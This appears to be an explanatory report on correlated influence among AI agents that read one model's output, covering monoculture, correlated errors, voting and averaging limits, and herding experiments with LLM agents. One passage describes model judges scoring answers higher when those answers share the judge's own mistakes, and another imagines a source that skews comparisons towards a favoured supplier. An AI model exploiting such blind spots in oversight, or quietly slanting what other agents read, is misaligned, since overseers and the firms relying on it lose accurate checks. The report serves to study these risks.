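# Correlated influence when one AI model's outputs become inputs for many other agents

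## One AI source and many agents that read it

Correlated influence is the effect that one AI model has on many others when its output becomes their input. If many agents use the same summary, news feed, shared memory file or set of training examples written by one model, any error or slant in the text reaches all of them. The subject is part of the study of multi-agent systems. It draws on the economics of herding and on statistics, where correlated errors do not average out as independent ones do.

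Suppose that a thousand unrelated firms each use an AI agent to buy packaging materials. Every morning, a model at an information company uses shipping records, price lists and trade news to write a briefing with expected prices, delivery times and a reliability rating for each supplier. All thousand agents read the briefing before they place the day's orders. One morning, the model confuses two companies with similar names and reports that a solvent supplier has gone bankrupt. By noon, all thousand firms have stopped buying from that supplier, though none of them consulted another.

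Parts of this arrangement already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes agents from the company Pactum that negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within set limits. It also sketches a purchasing agent that picks a product-comparison service from a public directory of tools for agents, where no review board would remove a service that skewed its comparisons. Models increasingly write such tools. The report cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of tools in early 2025 and 62% a year later. When Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connect their agents to one another by design. The thousand purchasing agents don't need such connections to share a source, because they only have to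 read the same page.

### Source, reader and path

An agent is an AI model set up to make decisions or take actions, not only to answer questions. Reid and colleagues call a system an agent if it plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats the process. The source is the model whose text many agents take in, or the text itself. A reader is an agent that takes in that text.

The briefing can reach a purchasing agent by two routes. On the context path, the agent receives the text as part of its input while it works. The text influences the agent immediately, but the influence mostly ends when the text is gone, unless the agent has stored a note of it. On the training path, the text changes the agent's parameters, the numbers inside a model that determine how it responds. For example, if a developer trains a new purchasing model on three years of old briefings that always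 rated one region's suppliers too low, the model may do the same even when it sees no briefing. A firm cannot undo this by cancelling its subscription. Training on model-written text over several generations of models can also cause model collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy.

### Three causes of similar behaviour

If a thousand purchasing agents order from the same supplier on the same day, it may be because they read the same briefing, because they run on the same model, or because they are copying one another. Writers on the subject often fail to distinguish these causes, although each can operate without the other two and each needs a different fix.

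The shared model alone can push all thousand agents in the same direction, even if there is no briefing, no agent can see another's orders, and each has only the quotations its own firm received. If the model underrates the cost of late delivery, they will all lean towards cheap, slow suppliers. Different models also share faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the mistakes of several hundred models and found that pairs often agree even when both are wrong, especially when they have the same developer or architecture. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* puts the rate of agreement at roughly 60%. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time.

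Buying from different developers does not remove the problem, because accurate models resemble one another even when different companies make them. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They found that general capability predicted how closely two models' trades moved together, excluding the part that corrected mispricing, but a shared provider did not. The two studies agree about capability, but seven models make only 21 pairs, so the larger comparison deserves more weight on the effect of a shared provider.

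Even if the thousand agents run on unrelated models and cannot see one another, a shared briefing that understates a supplier's delivery time by a week will lead every agent that trusts it to make the same mistake.

Agents can copy one another without sharing a model or a briefing if they can see what others have chosen. For example, a marketplace may display how many buyers have ordered from each supplier. If a few early agents happen to choose the same supplier, later agents take the count as a sign of quality. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) gives its agents a similar count. Each agent's prompt states how many of its contacts have already passed a post on, and the agent then chooses whether to do the same. Economists call a sequence of choices an information cascade when each agent rationally ignores its own evidence and follows earlier choices.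 Copying requires some agents to act before others, whereas a common model or source can align agents that all act at the same time.

In practice the causes combine. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) measures how strongly, using groups of four copies of one model. Each copy was asked, without communicating with the others, whether it would participate in an activity. The group's penalty was the squared distance between the share that participated and a target of one third. Each prompt also included an identifier, a long random string irrelevant to the task. When each copy had a different identifier, the groups did about as well as four independent random draws would. When all four copies saw the same identifier, 91% of the groups running GPT-6 Sol and 88% of those running Gemini 3.8 Flash were unanimous,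 compared with the 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The choices fitted a simple rule in which a copy reads the identifier as a number and participates if it falls in the lowest third of the possible range.

So in this task, agents running the same model made strongly correlated choices when they shared an input, but only weakly correlated ones when their inputs were private. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point about agents that compete for limited capacity. They can safely follow the same random policy as long as their draws are independent, but problems arise when they reason alike over the same history. Using different models may not prevent the correlation. Given the same identifiers, GPT-6 Sol and the two Gemini models that Ezaki and colleagues tested chose alike in 91% to 95% of cases, compared with the 53% expected if their choices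 were independent. That comparison used single answers, and nobody has yet run the group task with mixed models. The shared input was also a meaningless string rather than a text that a model wrote to inform others.

Ross and colleagues put the distinction between model and source into a formula. They first remove from each agent's action the part that responds to the true state of the market. What remains, *e*, is a sum of three terms:

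*e* = *m* + *s* + *n*

Here *m* is common to all agents of one model family, *s* is common to every agent because they share an environment, and *n* is specific to each agent. In a population drawn from many model families, the different values of *m* partly cancel, but the shared *s* does not. If a firm switches its purchasing agent to an unusual model and the agent keeps reading the briefing, it no longer shares *m* with most other agents but still shares *s*. The formula has no separate term for copying.

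### Homogenization and steering

A source can change a population of agents in two ways. Homogenization reduces the variety of what the agents believe, produce or do. Steering shifts the whole population in one direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Detecting either requires an independent baseline, which is what the same agents would decide if they could see neither the source nor one another.

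Suppose that without the briefing, the thousand agents would forecast next month's price of cardboard at anywhere from $80 to $120 a pallet, with an average of $100. If the briefing gives a forecast of $100 and every agent adopts it, the briefing homogenizes the forecasts without steering them, since they no longer vary but their average is unchanged. If the briefing instead leads each agent to add $10 to its own forecast, it steers the average to $110 but doesn't homogenize the forecasts, which now range from $90 to $130 and are as spread out as before. A briefing that persuades every agent to forecast $110 does both.

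The difference is harder to see with yes-or-no decisions, because the members of a unanimous group must all choose yes or all choose no. It shows up over many groups or many days. Ezaki and colleagues found the same average participation in groups that shared an identifier as in groups with private ones, so checking only that average would have revealed nothing wrong. Yet the penalty rose from about 0.05 with private identifiers to about 0.2 with shared ones, which is higher than the 0.11 a group would have scored if nobody ever participated.

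Steering also occurred in the same study. In one condition, the four identifiers differed but all began with the same timestamp, which put them all in the lowest third of the range. Participation rose to 95% in one model and 93% in the other, against a target of 33%. Nobody had intended the timestamp as a signal. This is not a pure case of steering, because participation that close to 100% also leaves little variety.

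### Where the concern came from

The worry about relying on one shared system is older than language models. Farmers know that a single pathogen can destroy a field planted with one crop variety, and computer-security researchers long ago applied the comparison to networks in which every machine runs the same software. Legal scholars applied it to credit scoring after the financial crisis. In all these versions, the shared system does well until a rare, unexpected shock hits it.

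Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, can do harm even without a shock. They studied two firms that each hire one person from a common pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its ranked list. If both use the algorithm, they have the same list, and the firm that chooses second gets the next name on it.

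The proof compares the total value the two firms expect when both use the algorithm with the total when both use human evaluators. *U*(H) is the value that the firm choosing first expects from its own human evaluator. *U*(AH) is the value that the firm choosing second expects from its own human evaluator when its rival used the algorithm, and *U*(HH) is the same value when its rival used a human. At the level of accuracy where a firm whose rival uses the algorithm would do equally well with either method, the two firms together get *U*(H) + *U*(AH) if both use the algorithm and *U*(H) + *U*(HH) if both use human evaluators. The second total is larger because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. If the algorithm is very slightly more accurate than this, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither had it.

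The argument also depends on independent opinions being valuable. This means that when two equally accurate rankings put different candidates first, the first candidate on either list must be better on average than the second on that list. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that common models of noisy ranking meet both conditions.

Their theorem is about losses to the firms, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at the people being judged. It uses the term outcome homogenization for cases where the same individuals get a bad result from every decision-maker. Its measure is the observed share of people whom all the systems fail, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. For example, if two screening systems each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, and their errors are independent, we would expect both to wrongly reject the same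 1%. If the observed share is 5%, the ratio is 5.

The experiments only partly supported the hypothesis. Models trained on the same data generally failed the same people more often than models trained on separate samples from the same population. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, gave mixed results. In the image tasks, the models trained from scratch, which shared no foundation model, had the most similar failures. A follow-up examined commercial systems from companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) reports that in every setting, the systems all failed or all succeeded more often than the baseline predicted.

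This early work dealt with systems that score or classify. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They reason that only a few well-funded companies can train leading models, so many agents will run on a small number of them and inherit the same failures, biases and security holes. They add that overlapping training data could make this worse, as could training on other models' output, which this report calls the training path.

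Later work gave each of the three causes a name. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) listed "monoculture collapse", which comes from similar models, separately from "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors. Their 2026 report added "correlated decision-making at scale" for agents that act on common signals. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) instead distinguishes "primary" similarity from "strategic" similarity, which its experiments isolate with coordination games.

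### The case for a shared source

The thousand firms may still be right to keep the briefing. Having one model read the trade news once costs far less than having a thousand agents each read all of it, and a correction at the source reaches every reader the same morning. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge the same saving in machine learning generally, where sharing datasets and models spreads the cost of building them over many users.

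A shared source is also often more accurate than what a reader could find alone. In the simulated market of Ross and colleagues, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as AI traders with a good signal of that value replaced traders who bought and sold at random. This held for all three models tested, but the benefit reversed when the researchers gave every AI trader the same false commentary. The comparison favors the AI traders because random traders are easy to beat, and it does not show whether one common signal is better than many private ones of equal quality.

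Common information also helps agents coordinate, including when they need to act differently from one another. In the participation task of Ezaki and colleagues, four agents acting independently can expect a penalty of about 0.056, compared with 0.007 if exactly one participates. The agents need agreed roles to achieve this, and a shared source could assign them. For example, a briefing that sent each purchasing agent to a different supplier would spread orders more evenly than a thousand agents choosing separately.

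There is a limit on the damage that Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan described. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends their hiring model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that when each firm picks its advice selfishly, the total value of the hires is still at least half of the best achievable total, though losing half would be a large loss. The proof requires that, for any two candidates, each source is more likely to rank them in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice departs from that condition, and in the extreme it disappears. A noisy briefing would still satisfy the condition, unless its model consistently ranked a favoured supplier above better ones.

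## Why errors from a shared source do not average out

A large group usually gets closer to the truth than its members do because they err in different directions and their errors cancel. But when a thousand agents read the same briefing, even a small error in it reaches all of them, and adding more readers does not cancel it.

### The variance of an average

Suppose each purchasing agent forecasts next month's price of cardboard. Its error has two parts:

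error of agent *i* = *c* + *u*ᵢ

Here *c* is the error that every agent shares, and *u*ᵢ is the error private to agent *i*. Both vary from day to day around zero, and the private errors are unrelated to *c* and to one another. Let *s*² be the variance of one agent's total error, which is the average of its square. Two agents' errors have only *c* in common, so the error correlation *r* is the fraction of *s*² that comes from *c*. The shared error therefore has variance *rs*², and the private error has variance (1 − *r*)*s*².

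If *n* agents average their forecasts, the private parts partly cancel and contribute only (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n*. The shared part is in every forecast, so it passes into the average unchanged. The variance of the average is the sum of the two:

*rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*n* = (*s*²/*n*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the agents' errors are independent (*r* = 0), the variance of their average is *s*²/*n*. If the errors are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), the variance stays at *s*², so the average of a thousand agents' estimates is no more accurate than a single estimate.

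The effective number of agents is the number of independent agents whose average would have the same variance. That is:

effective number = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

If the correlation *r* between any two agents' errors is 0.2, then 100 agents count as 100/20.8, or about 4.8, independent agents. As the number of agents *n* grows, this effective number approaches 1/*r*, so it never exceeds 5. If a single forecast has a standard deviation of $10, averaging 100 independent forecasts reduces it to $1. With *r* = 0.2, averaging 100 forecasts reduces it only to $4.56, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to $4.48.

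| Error correlation *r* | 10 agents count as | 100 agents count as | 1,000 agents count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A correlation too small to notice between any two agents' errors can still cause most of the error in a large group's average. At *r* = 0.01, averaging ten agents is nearly as accurate as averaging ten independent ones, but averaging a thousand is only about as accurate as averaging 91 independent ones.

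Giving more weight to the more reliable agents does not remove the limit. The weights add up to one, so *c* enters a weighted average in full, as it does a plain one. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Parks and Alharthi, 2026) derives the same variance formula for language-model agents and makes this point about weighting.

Parks and Alharthi also use the formula to infer *r* from an experiment with copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The copies updated a number over 12 steps, with either one agent per step or four agents proposing answers and a judge combining them. The total error was 1.77 times larger with single agents, but it should have been 2 times larger if the judge were averaging four independent agents. They conclude that *r* was at most about 0.06, although their formula gives about 0.09 for a ratio of 1.77. Neither figure is reliable, because the judge could work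 out its own answer instead of averaging the proposals.

The variance formula also leaves out errors that never change. If the briefing understates the price by $5 every day, the average forecast will be $5 too low, however many agents contribute. A constant error doesn't affect the variance or *r*, so a group can have a low *r* and still produce an average forecast that is far from the true price.

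### A majority of copies

Votes follow the same logic as averages. Suppose 101 agents each decide whether a supplier will deliver on time, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about once in 77,000 decisions. Now suppose they all copy a source that is right 90% of the time. Each agent is more accurate than before, but the majority is now wrong about once in 10 decisions.

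A firm that checks only its own agent will see the improvement and keep the source. If nothing depends on the majority, the firm is right to keep it, because an average of about 10 of the 101 agents are now wrong each day instead of 30. The shared source does harm when someone relies on the agents' combined judgment, or when errors do more damage if they happen on the same day, as in a market where all the traders sell at once.

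The majority becomes less accurate well before every agent copies the source. If 20 of the 101 agents copy it and the other 81 decide for themselves, the majority is right about 99.3% of the time. That falls to about 94% with 30 copying and to 90% with 50 copying, the same as if all 101 copied. With 50 copying, when the source is wrong, all 51 remaining agents would have to be right to outvote the copiers.

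The loss depends on how the source reaches its answer. If the source were the majority vote of 101 independent agents, every reader could copy it and be right more than 99.99% of the time. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) applies this argument to hiring. One algorithm that pools many independent estimates of each candidate can do at least as well as many firms with separate algorithms, because it can simulate their decisions. In the paper's comparisons, the pooled algorithm performed best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse. So the number of independent estimates behind a source matters more than the number of agents reading it. If an AI source gathers estimates by asking many models, the independence of those estimates depends on how independent the models are.

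### How correlated models are before they share a source

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* has the largest set of measurements. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. It compares each pair of models only on questions that both got wrong, because two good models will often agree by both being right.

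The 60% agreement rate that Gradient Institute cites comes from HELM. The Hugging Face questions mostly have ten options, so two models guessing at random among the wrong options would agree 12.7% of the time. The actual rate was 42.3%, and every pair agreed more often than random guessing would predict. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

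The main factors that make models alike differ between the two leaderboards. On HELM, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points, sharing an architecture added about 8, and accuracy added between 1 and 2.

The 0.6 figure for agreement on wrong answers can't be used as *r* in the variance formula. The closest figure to *r* comes from a third test in the same study, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. At that correlation, 20 models count as about 1.5 independent ones. The 0.65 probably overstates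 *r*, because any quirk of the human rater goes into every model's apparent error and makes the errors look more alike.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses all the questions and also takes account of how confident each model is. It compares the observed agreement between two models, *A*, with the agreement *E* expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options:

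similarity = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

Similarity is 0 for models that agree as often as independent ones would and 1 for models that always agree with full confidence. For example, two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions should agree about 65% of the time by chance. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is 0.15/0.35, or about 0.42.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind developers normally turn into agents.

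Both studies used multiple-choice questions, but most sources and agents write free text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers per request from each. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Within a single model, it exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the developer Qwen produced an identical sentence.

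Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two independent answers to the same request would be. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random, but most of those pairs come from different requests, and they offer the figure only as a reference for the scale. For a stricter comparison, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, took pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. They found that 20% to 32% of these pairs had a similarity above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither group collected human answers, so we don't know how much of it is specific to AI models.

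Schaeffer and colleagues also reran the best-known example from *Artificial Hivemind*, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two visible groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. In the rerun, which used 15 newer models from three companies, 80.5% of answers used the river, and many rarer comparisons made up the rest. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. This corrects the earlier description, but the answers were still concentrated on one image. The result is evidence of homogenization, not shared error, because a request for a metaphor has no correct answer.

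### Monoculture or multiplicity

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, question how similar models are when they make decisions about people. They consider both the worry about monoculture, in which models behave alike, and the opposite worry about multiplicity, in which equally accurate models treat the same person differently and the result depends on which model a firm uses. They ran 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt, and found some support for both. The models resembled one another, but few people got a bad result from every model. Changing the prompt also varied a single model's predictions somewhat.

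That finding is more convincing because the researchers selected models with accuracy within 0.05 of the best, according to the study's code page, socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*. Weaker models would have added scattered mistakes of their own, making it even rarer for all the models to reject the same person.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* seems to contradict this. In its simulated job market, 20 firms each ranked the same applicants with a model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if firms ranked people at random. However, each firm turned away three quarters of the applicants, so far more people were at risk of rejection by all of them. Some of the people rejected everywhere were also poor candidates whom 20 careful, independent recruiters would have rejected.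 Applicants who found jobs benefited when all the firms used one model, because they got positions they preferred more.

Some of the disagreement is therefore about whether to measure how often every system fails the same person or how far that rate exceeds chance. A rate can be low and still exceed chance. In a study of hiring algorithms in actual use, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) found that among people who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, which is more than chance would produce.

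The harder disagreement is over what "chance" should mean. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and two models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones, with unrelated errors within each half. Each model is right 70% of the time overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy predicts that they will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of questions. The actual figure is about 70%. The models look correlated by that baseline, but only because the same questions are hard for both.

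In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* to test whether question difficulty explained the similarity between models. When they added difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess correlations shrank sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. Goel and colleagues had concluded that difficulty was not a significant problem, because models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, but they were testing whether it explained why similarity rises with capability.

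Their adjustment can also hide dependence between models. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so the method infers difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If all the models share a blind spot, the question looks hard. Jo and colleagues showed this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost uncorrelated. As they added models from other companies, the correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared. For HELM, they could not tell whether the models are independent or too alike for the method to detect it. The Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that matched who made them rather than which subjects they were good at, and Jo and colleagues concluded that some monoculture exists there.

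They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement, so the data alone cannot settle the dispute. The right baseline depends on what someone wants to know. A firm deciding whether to buy models from more developers should use a baseline that allows for difficulty, because buying more models will not make a question easier if it is hard for all of them. Someone who wants to know how far to trust the agents' combined answer should not, because shared errors affect the majority's accuracy whatever their cause. If 101 agents have the accuracies in the example above, 95% on easy questions and 45% on hard ones, the majority is almost always right on the easy half but right only about 16% of the time on the hard half. Overall it is right 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent. A baseline that allows for difficulty would show no excess correlation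 in this case, so *r* in this section's formulas should include the correlation caused by difficulty.

### What agreement is worth

Someone looking at a set of matching answers rarely knows *r*. Suppose ten agents, each right 70% of the time, all answer yes to a question where yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If they answered independently, the odds that yes is correct are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or nearly 4,800 to 1. If they all copied one agent, the odds are 7 to 3, the same as for that agent alone.

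Suppose there is only a 1% chance that all ten agents copied the same agent. Ten independent agents with this accuracy would agree unanimously less than 3% of the time, while ten copies always would. Their agreement raises the probability of copying from 1% to about 26%. The answer is then 92% likely to be right, compared with 99.98% if the agents were known to be independent. If the initial chance of copying is 10%, the answer is 76% likely to be right. As more agents agree, more of the remaining doubt comes from possible copying, which adding more agents of the same kind cannot remove.

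Agents that all make the same mistake look the same to an overseer as agents that have checked one another's work and found it correct. Gradient Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

A second model used as a judge has the same problem, because it marks a mistake as correct if it shares that mistake with the model it is checking. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' free-text answers without seeing the correct ones. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's large Llama model. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right only 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the Llama model. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted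 for accuracy. The effect was usually smaller for larger judges.

Agreement is even weaker evidence when agents can read one another's answers. *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that a later agent may agree with an earlier one because it found the earlier agent's reasoning persuasive, not because it checked the answer. On a set of mathematics problems, at least one agent found the correct answer on its own far more often than the tested methods for combining the agents' work produced it. Some of this gap is unavoidable, since no method can always identify the correct answer, but it shows that the combining methods lost correct answers that agents had already found.

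One proposed method keeps the agents apart until each has answered, then discounts the votes of agents known to be correlated. The discount for a pair depends on how much more accurate they are when they agree than the better agent is alone. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If they were independent, they would be right 94% of the time when they agreed, which closes about 70% of the gap between 80% and 100%. If past cases show that they are right only 84% of the time when they agree, their agreement closes 20% of the gap, and the method weights their votes at 0.2. This weight has to be calculated from past questions with known answers, because agreement on a new question doesn't show how often the agents are right when they agree.

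## How agents herd on one another's visible choices

In a marketplace that displays earlier orders, the first few choices can determine what all thousand firms buy, even if every agent reasons correctly and nobody has written a misleading briefing.

### The cascade model

The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described this process in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and named it an informational cascade, the term still used. The same year, Abhijit Banerjee independently reached essentially the same idea in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, which used a different set-up and called the result herding.

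In the simplest version, two suppliers, A and B, are equally likely to be the better one. Every agent has one private piece of evidence, which points to the better supplier 70% of the time. The agents choose in turn, and each sees all the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. If the evidence for A and B is tied, the agent follows its own private evidence.

The first agent has only its own evidence, so it follows that. Suppose it picks A. The second agent can infer that the first agent's evidence pointed to A. If the second agent's evidence also points to A, it picks A. If its evidence points to B, the two pieces cancel, and it follows its own evidence and picks B. Either way, anyone watching can tell from its choice which option its evidence pointed to.

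Now suppose both picked A. The third agent knows of two pieces of evidence for A, so it picks A even if its own evidence points to B, because A is still ahead by two to one. The fourth agent therefore learns nothing from the third agent's choice and faces the same decision. It also picks A, and so does every agent after it. This cascade started because one option got two ahead. If the first two agents had disagreed, their evidence would have cancelled out, and the third agent would have been in the same position as the first.

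The first two agents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree and the process restarts. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is on the wrong supplier is therefore

0.09/(0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09/0.58 ≈ 15.5%

This figure is the same whether ten or ten thousand agents follow, because the followers add no evidence. On average, only about 3.4 agents reveal what they know before a cascade begins, and in almost 99% of cases a cascade has begun by the tenth agent. A majority vote of 101 equally accurate agents who could not see one another's choices would almost never be wrong.

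More generally, if each agent's evidence is right with probability *a*, the cascade is wrong with probability

(1 − *a*)²/[*a*² + (1 − *a*)²]

This comes to about 6% for evidence that is 80% accurate and about 40% for evidence that is 55% accurate.

The chance of a wrong cascade also depends on how agents break ties. In the 1992 paper, an agent with tied evidence tosses a coin, which raises that chance to 24.7% at 70% accuracy. Under this rule, the second agent sometimes copies the first against its own evidence, so one misleading piece of evidence and a coin toss can start a cascade.

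Each agent is making a sensible choice. A follower in the 70% example is right 84.5% of the time, much more often than it would be alone. If it followed its own evidence instead, its choice would inform everyone after it, but it gains nothing from that. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a seriously harmful case in which patients waiting for a transplant turn down good kidneys because earlier patients in the queue turned them down.

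The result depends on the agents seeing only one another's choices. If they could also see one another's evidence, that evidence would keep accumulating even while they all chose the same supplier, and enough contrary evidence would lead them to switch.

### Why cascades are fragile in theory

In the theory, a cascade never becomes stronger after it starts. After two choices of A, an observer should be 84.5% confident in A. After a thousand more, the observer's confidence should still be 84.5%, because those thousand agents would have chosen A whatever their own evidence suggested. Some other kinds of conformity become harder to break as more people conform. If a group punishes dissenters, for example, each new member adds to the pressure.

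An agent in the cascade whose own evidence points to B is only 70% confident in A. One public report that points to B and is as accurate as a single agent's evidence cuts A's lead from two pieces of evidence to one. The next agent then follows its own evidence, which ends the cascade. In the coin-toss version, the same dissenting agent would be only 57% confident in A, so an even weaker report would be enough. An agent with better evidence than the rest can also end a cascade, but in the 70% example that evidence would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time.

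This suggests that a marketplace could stop a mistaken run on one supplier by publishing a single good test result. But the argument depends on agents knowing that most of the choices they see are copies. An agent that treats each choice as separate evidence will count every follower as more support for A, and after a few hundred followers one contrary report will hardly change its view. Such an agent would make cascades more likely to start and harder to stop.

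### The Music Lab experiment

The best-known experiment on herding in people is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants could listen to and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The researchers divided them among nine separate "worlds" that all started with no downloads. In eight worlds, participants saw how many earlier participants in their world had downloaded each song. In the ninth, independent world, they saw no counts. A song's success there indicated how appealing it was in itself, and the differences among the other eight worlds showed how much success depended on chance. The researchers ran the experiment twice, first with the songs arranged randomly in a grid and then in a list with the most downloaded at the top. The visible counts made success more unequal and less predictable, especially when the songs were ranked.

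In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with 168,480 agents on 13 models. They used an AI music service to write 48 new songs, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and gave the agents only the titles and lyrics. They also gave each agent a persona with an age, gender, country and two favourite kinds of music. Each agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one to others.

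Every model had 17 worlds of its own:

- **One independent world** of 1,440 agents, who saw the titles in random order and no counts.
- **Eight weak-influence worlds** of 720 agents each, who saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, again in random order.
- **Eight strong-influence worlds** of 720 agents each, who saw the same kind of counts in a list with the most recommended songs first.

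The counts came entirely from earlier agents in the same world. Agents saw them both when picking songs to read and when deciding what to recommend.

### What the counts changed

The independent world is the independent baseline for this experiment. Hashemi and colleagues measured how far each influence world departed from it with a standard quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence. If a song's share of all recommendations is *w* in the influence world and *v* in the independent world, the divergence is the sum over all songs of

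*w* × log(*w*/*v*)

The divergence is zero if every song has the same share in both worlds. All 13 models diverged from their baselines under both kinds of influence, and the average in the strong-influence worlds was 1.19. With natural logarithms, a divergence of 1.19 would result if all the recommendations went to a set of songs that had received only 30% of them in the independent world.

Divergence averaged about 0.5 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and 1.62 for the other eight models. Putting the most recommended songs first increased divergence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

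Counts also made outcomes depend on chance. Hashemi and colleagues compared each song's share across all pairs of worlds with the same model and conditions. In the strong-influence worlds, the average difference was 2.4 percentage points, more than the average song's share of 2.1%. Making two such worlds match would require moving about 57% of the recommendations in one of them to different songs, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent world.

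The counts therefore made the agents' choices more alike within each world, but pushed different worlds towards different songs. Someone who saw only one world would find a clear favourite and could easily assume it was the best song. A firm looking at a marketplace is in this position, because it never sees what would have happened if other agents had ordered first.

The early choices had a lasting effect. For each song, Hashemi and colleagues correlated its share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents. They compared that correlation with the one between the song's shares in the influence and independent worlds.

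| Population | Match with independent choices, weak influence | Match with independent choices, strong influence | Match with first 30, weak influence | Match with first 30, strong influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (original Music Lab) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models (average) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models (average) | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
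| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

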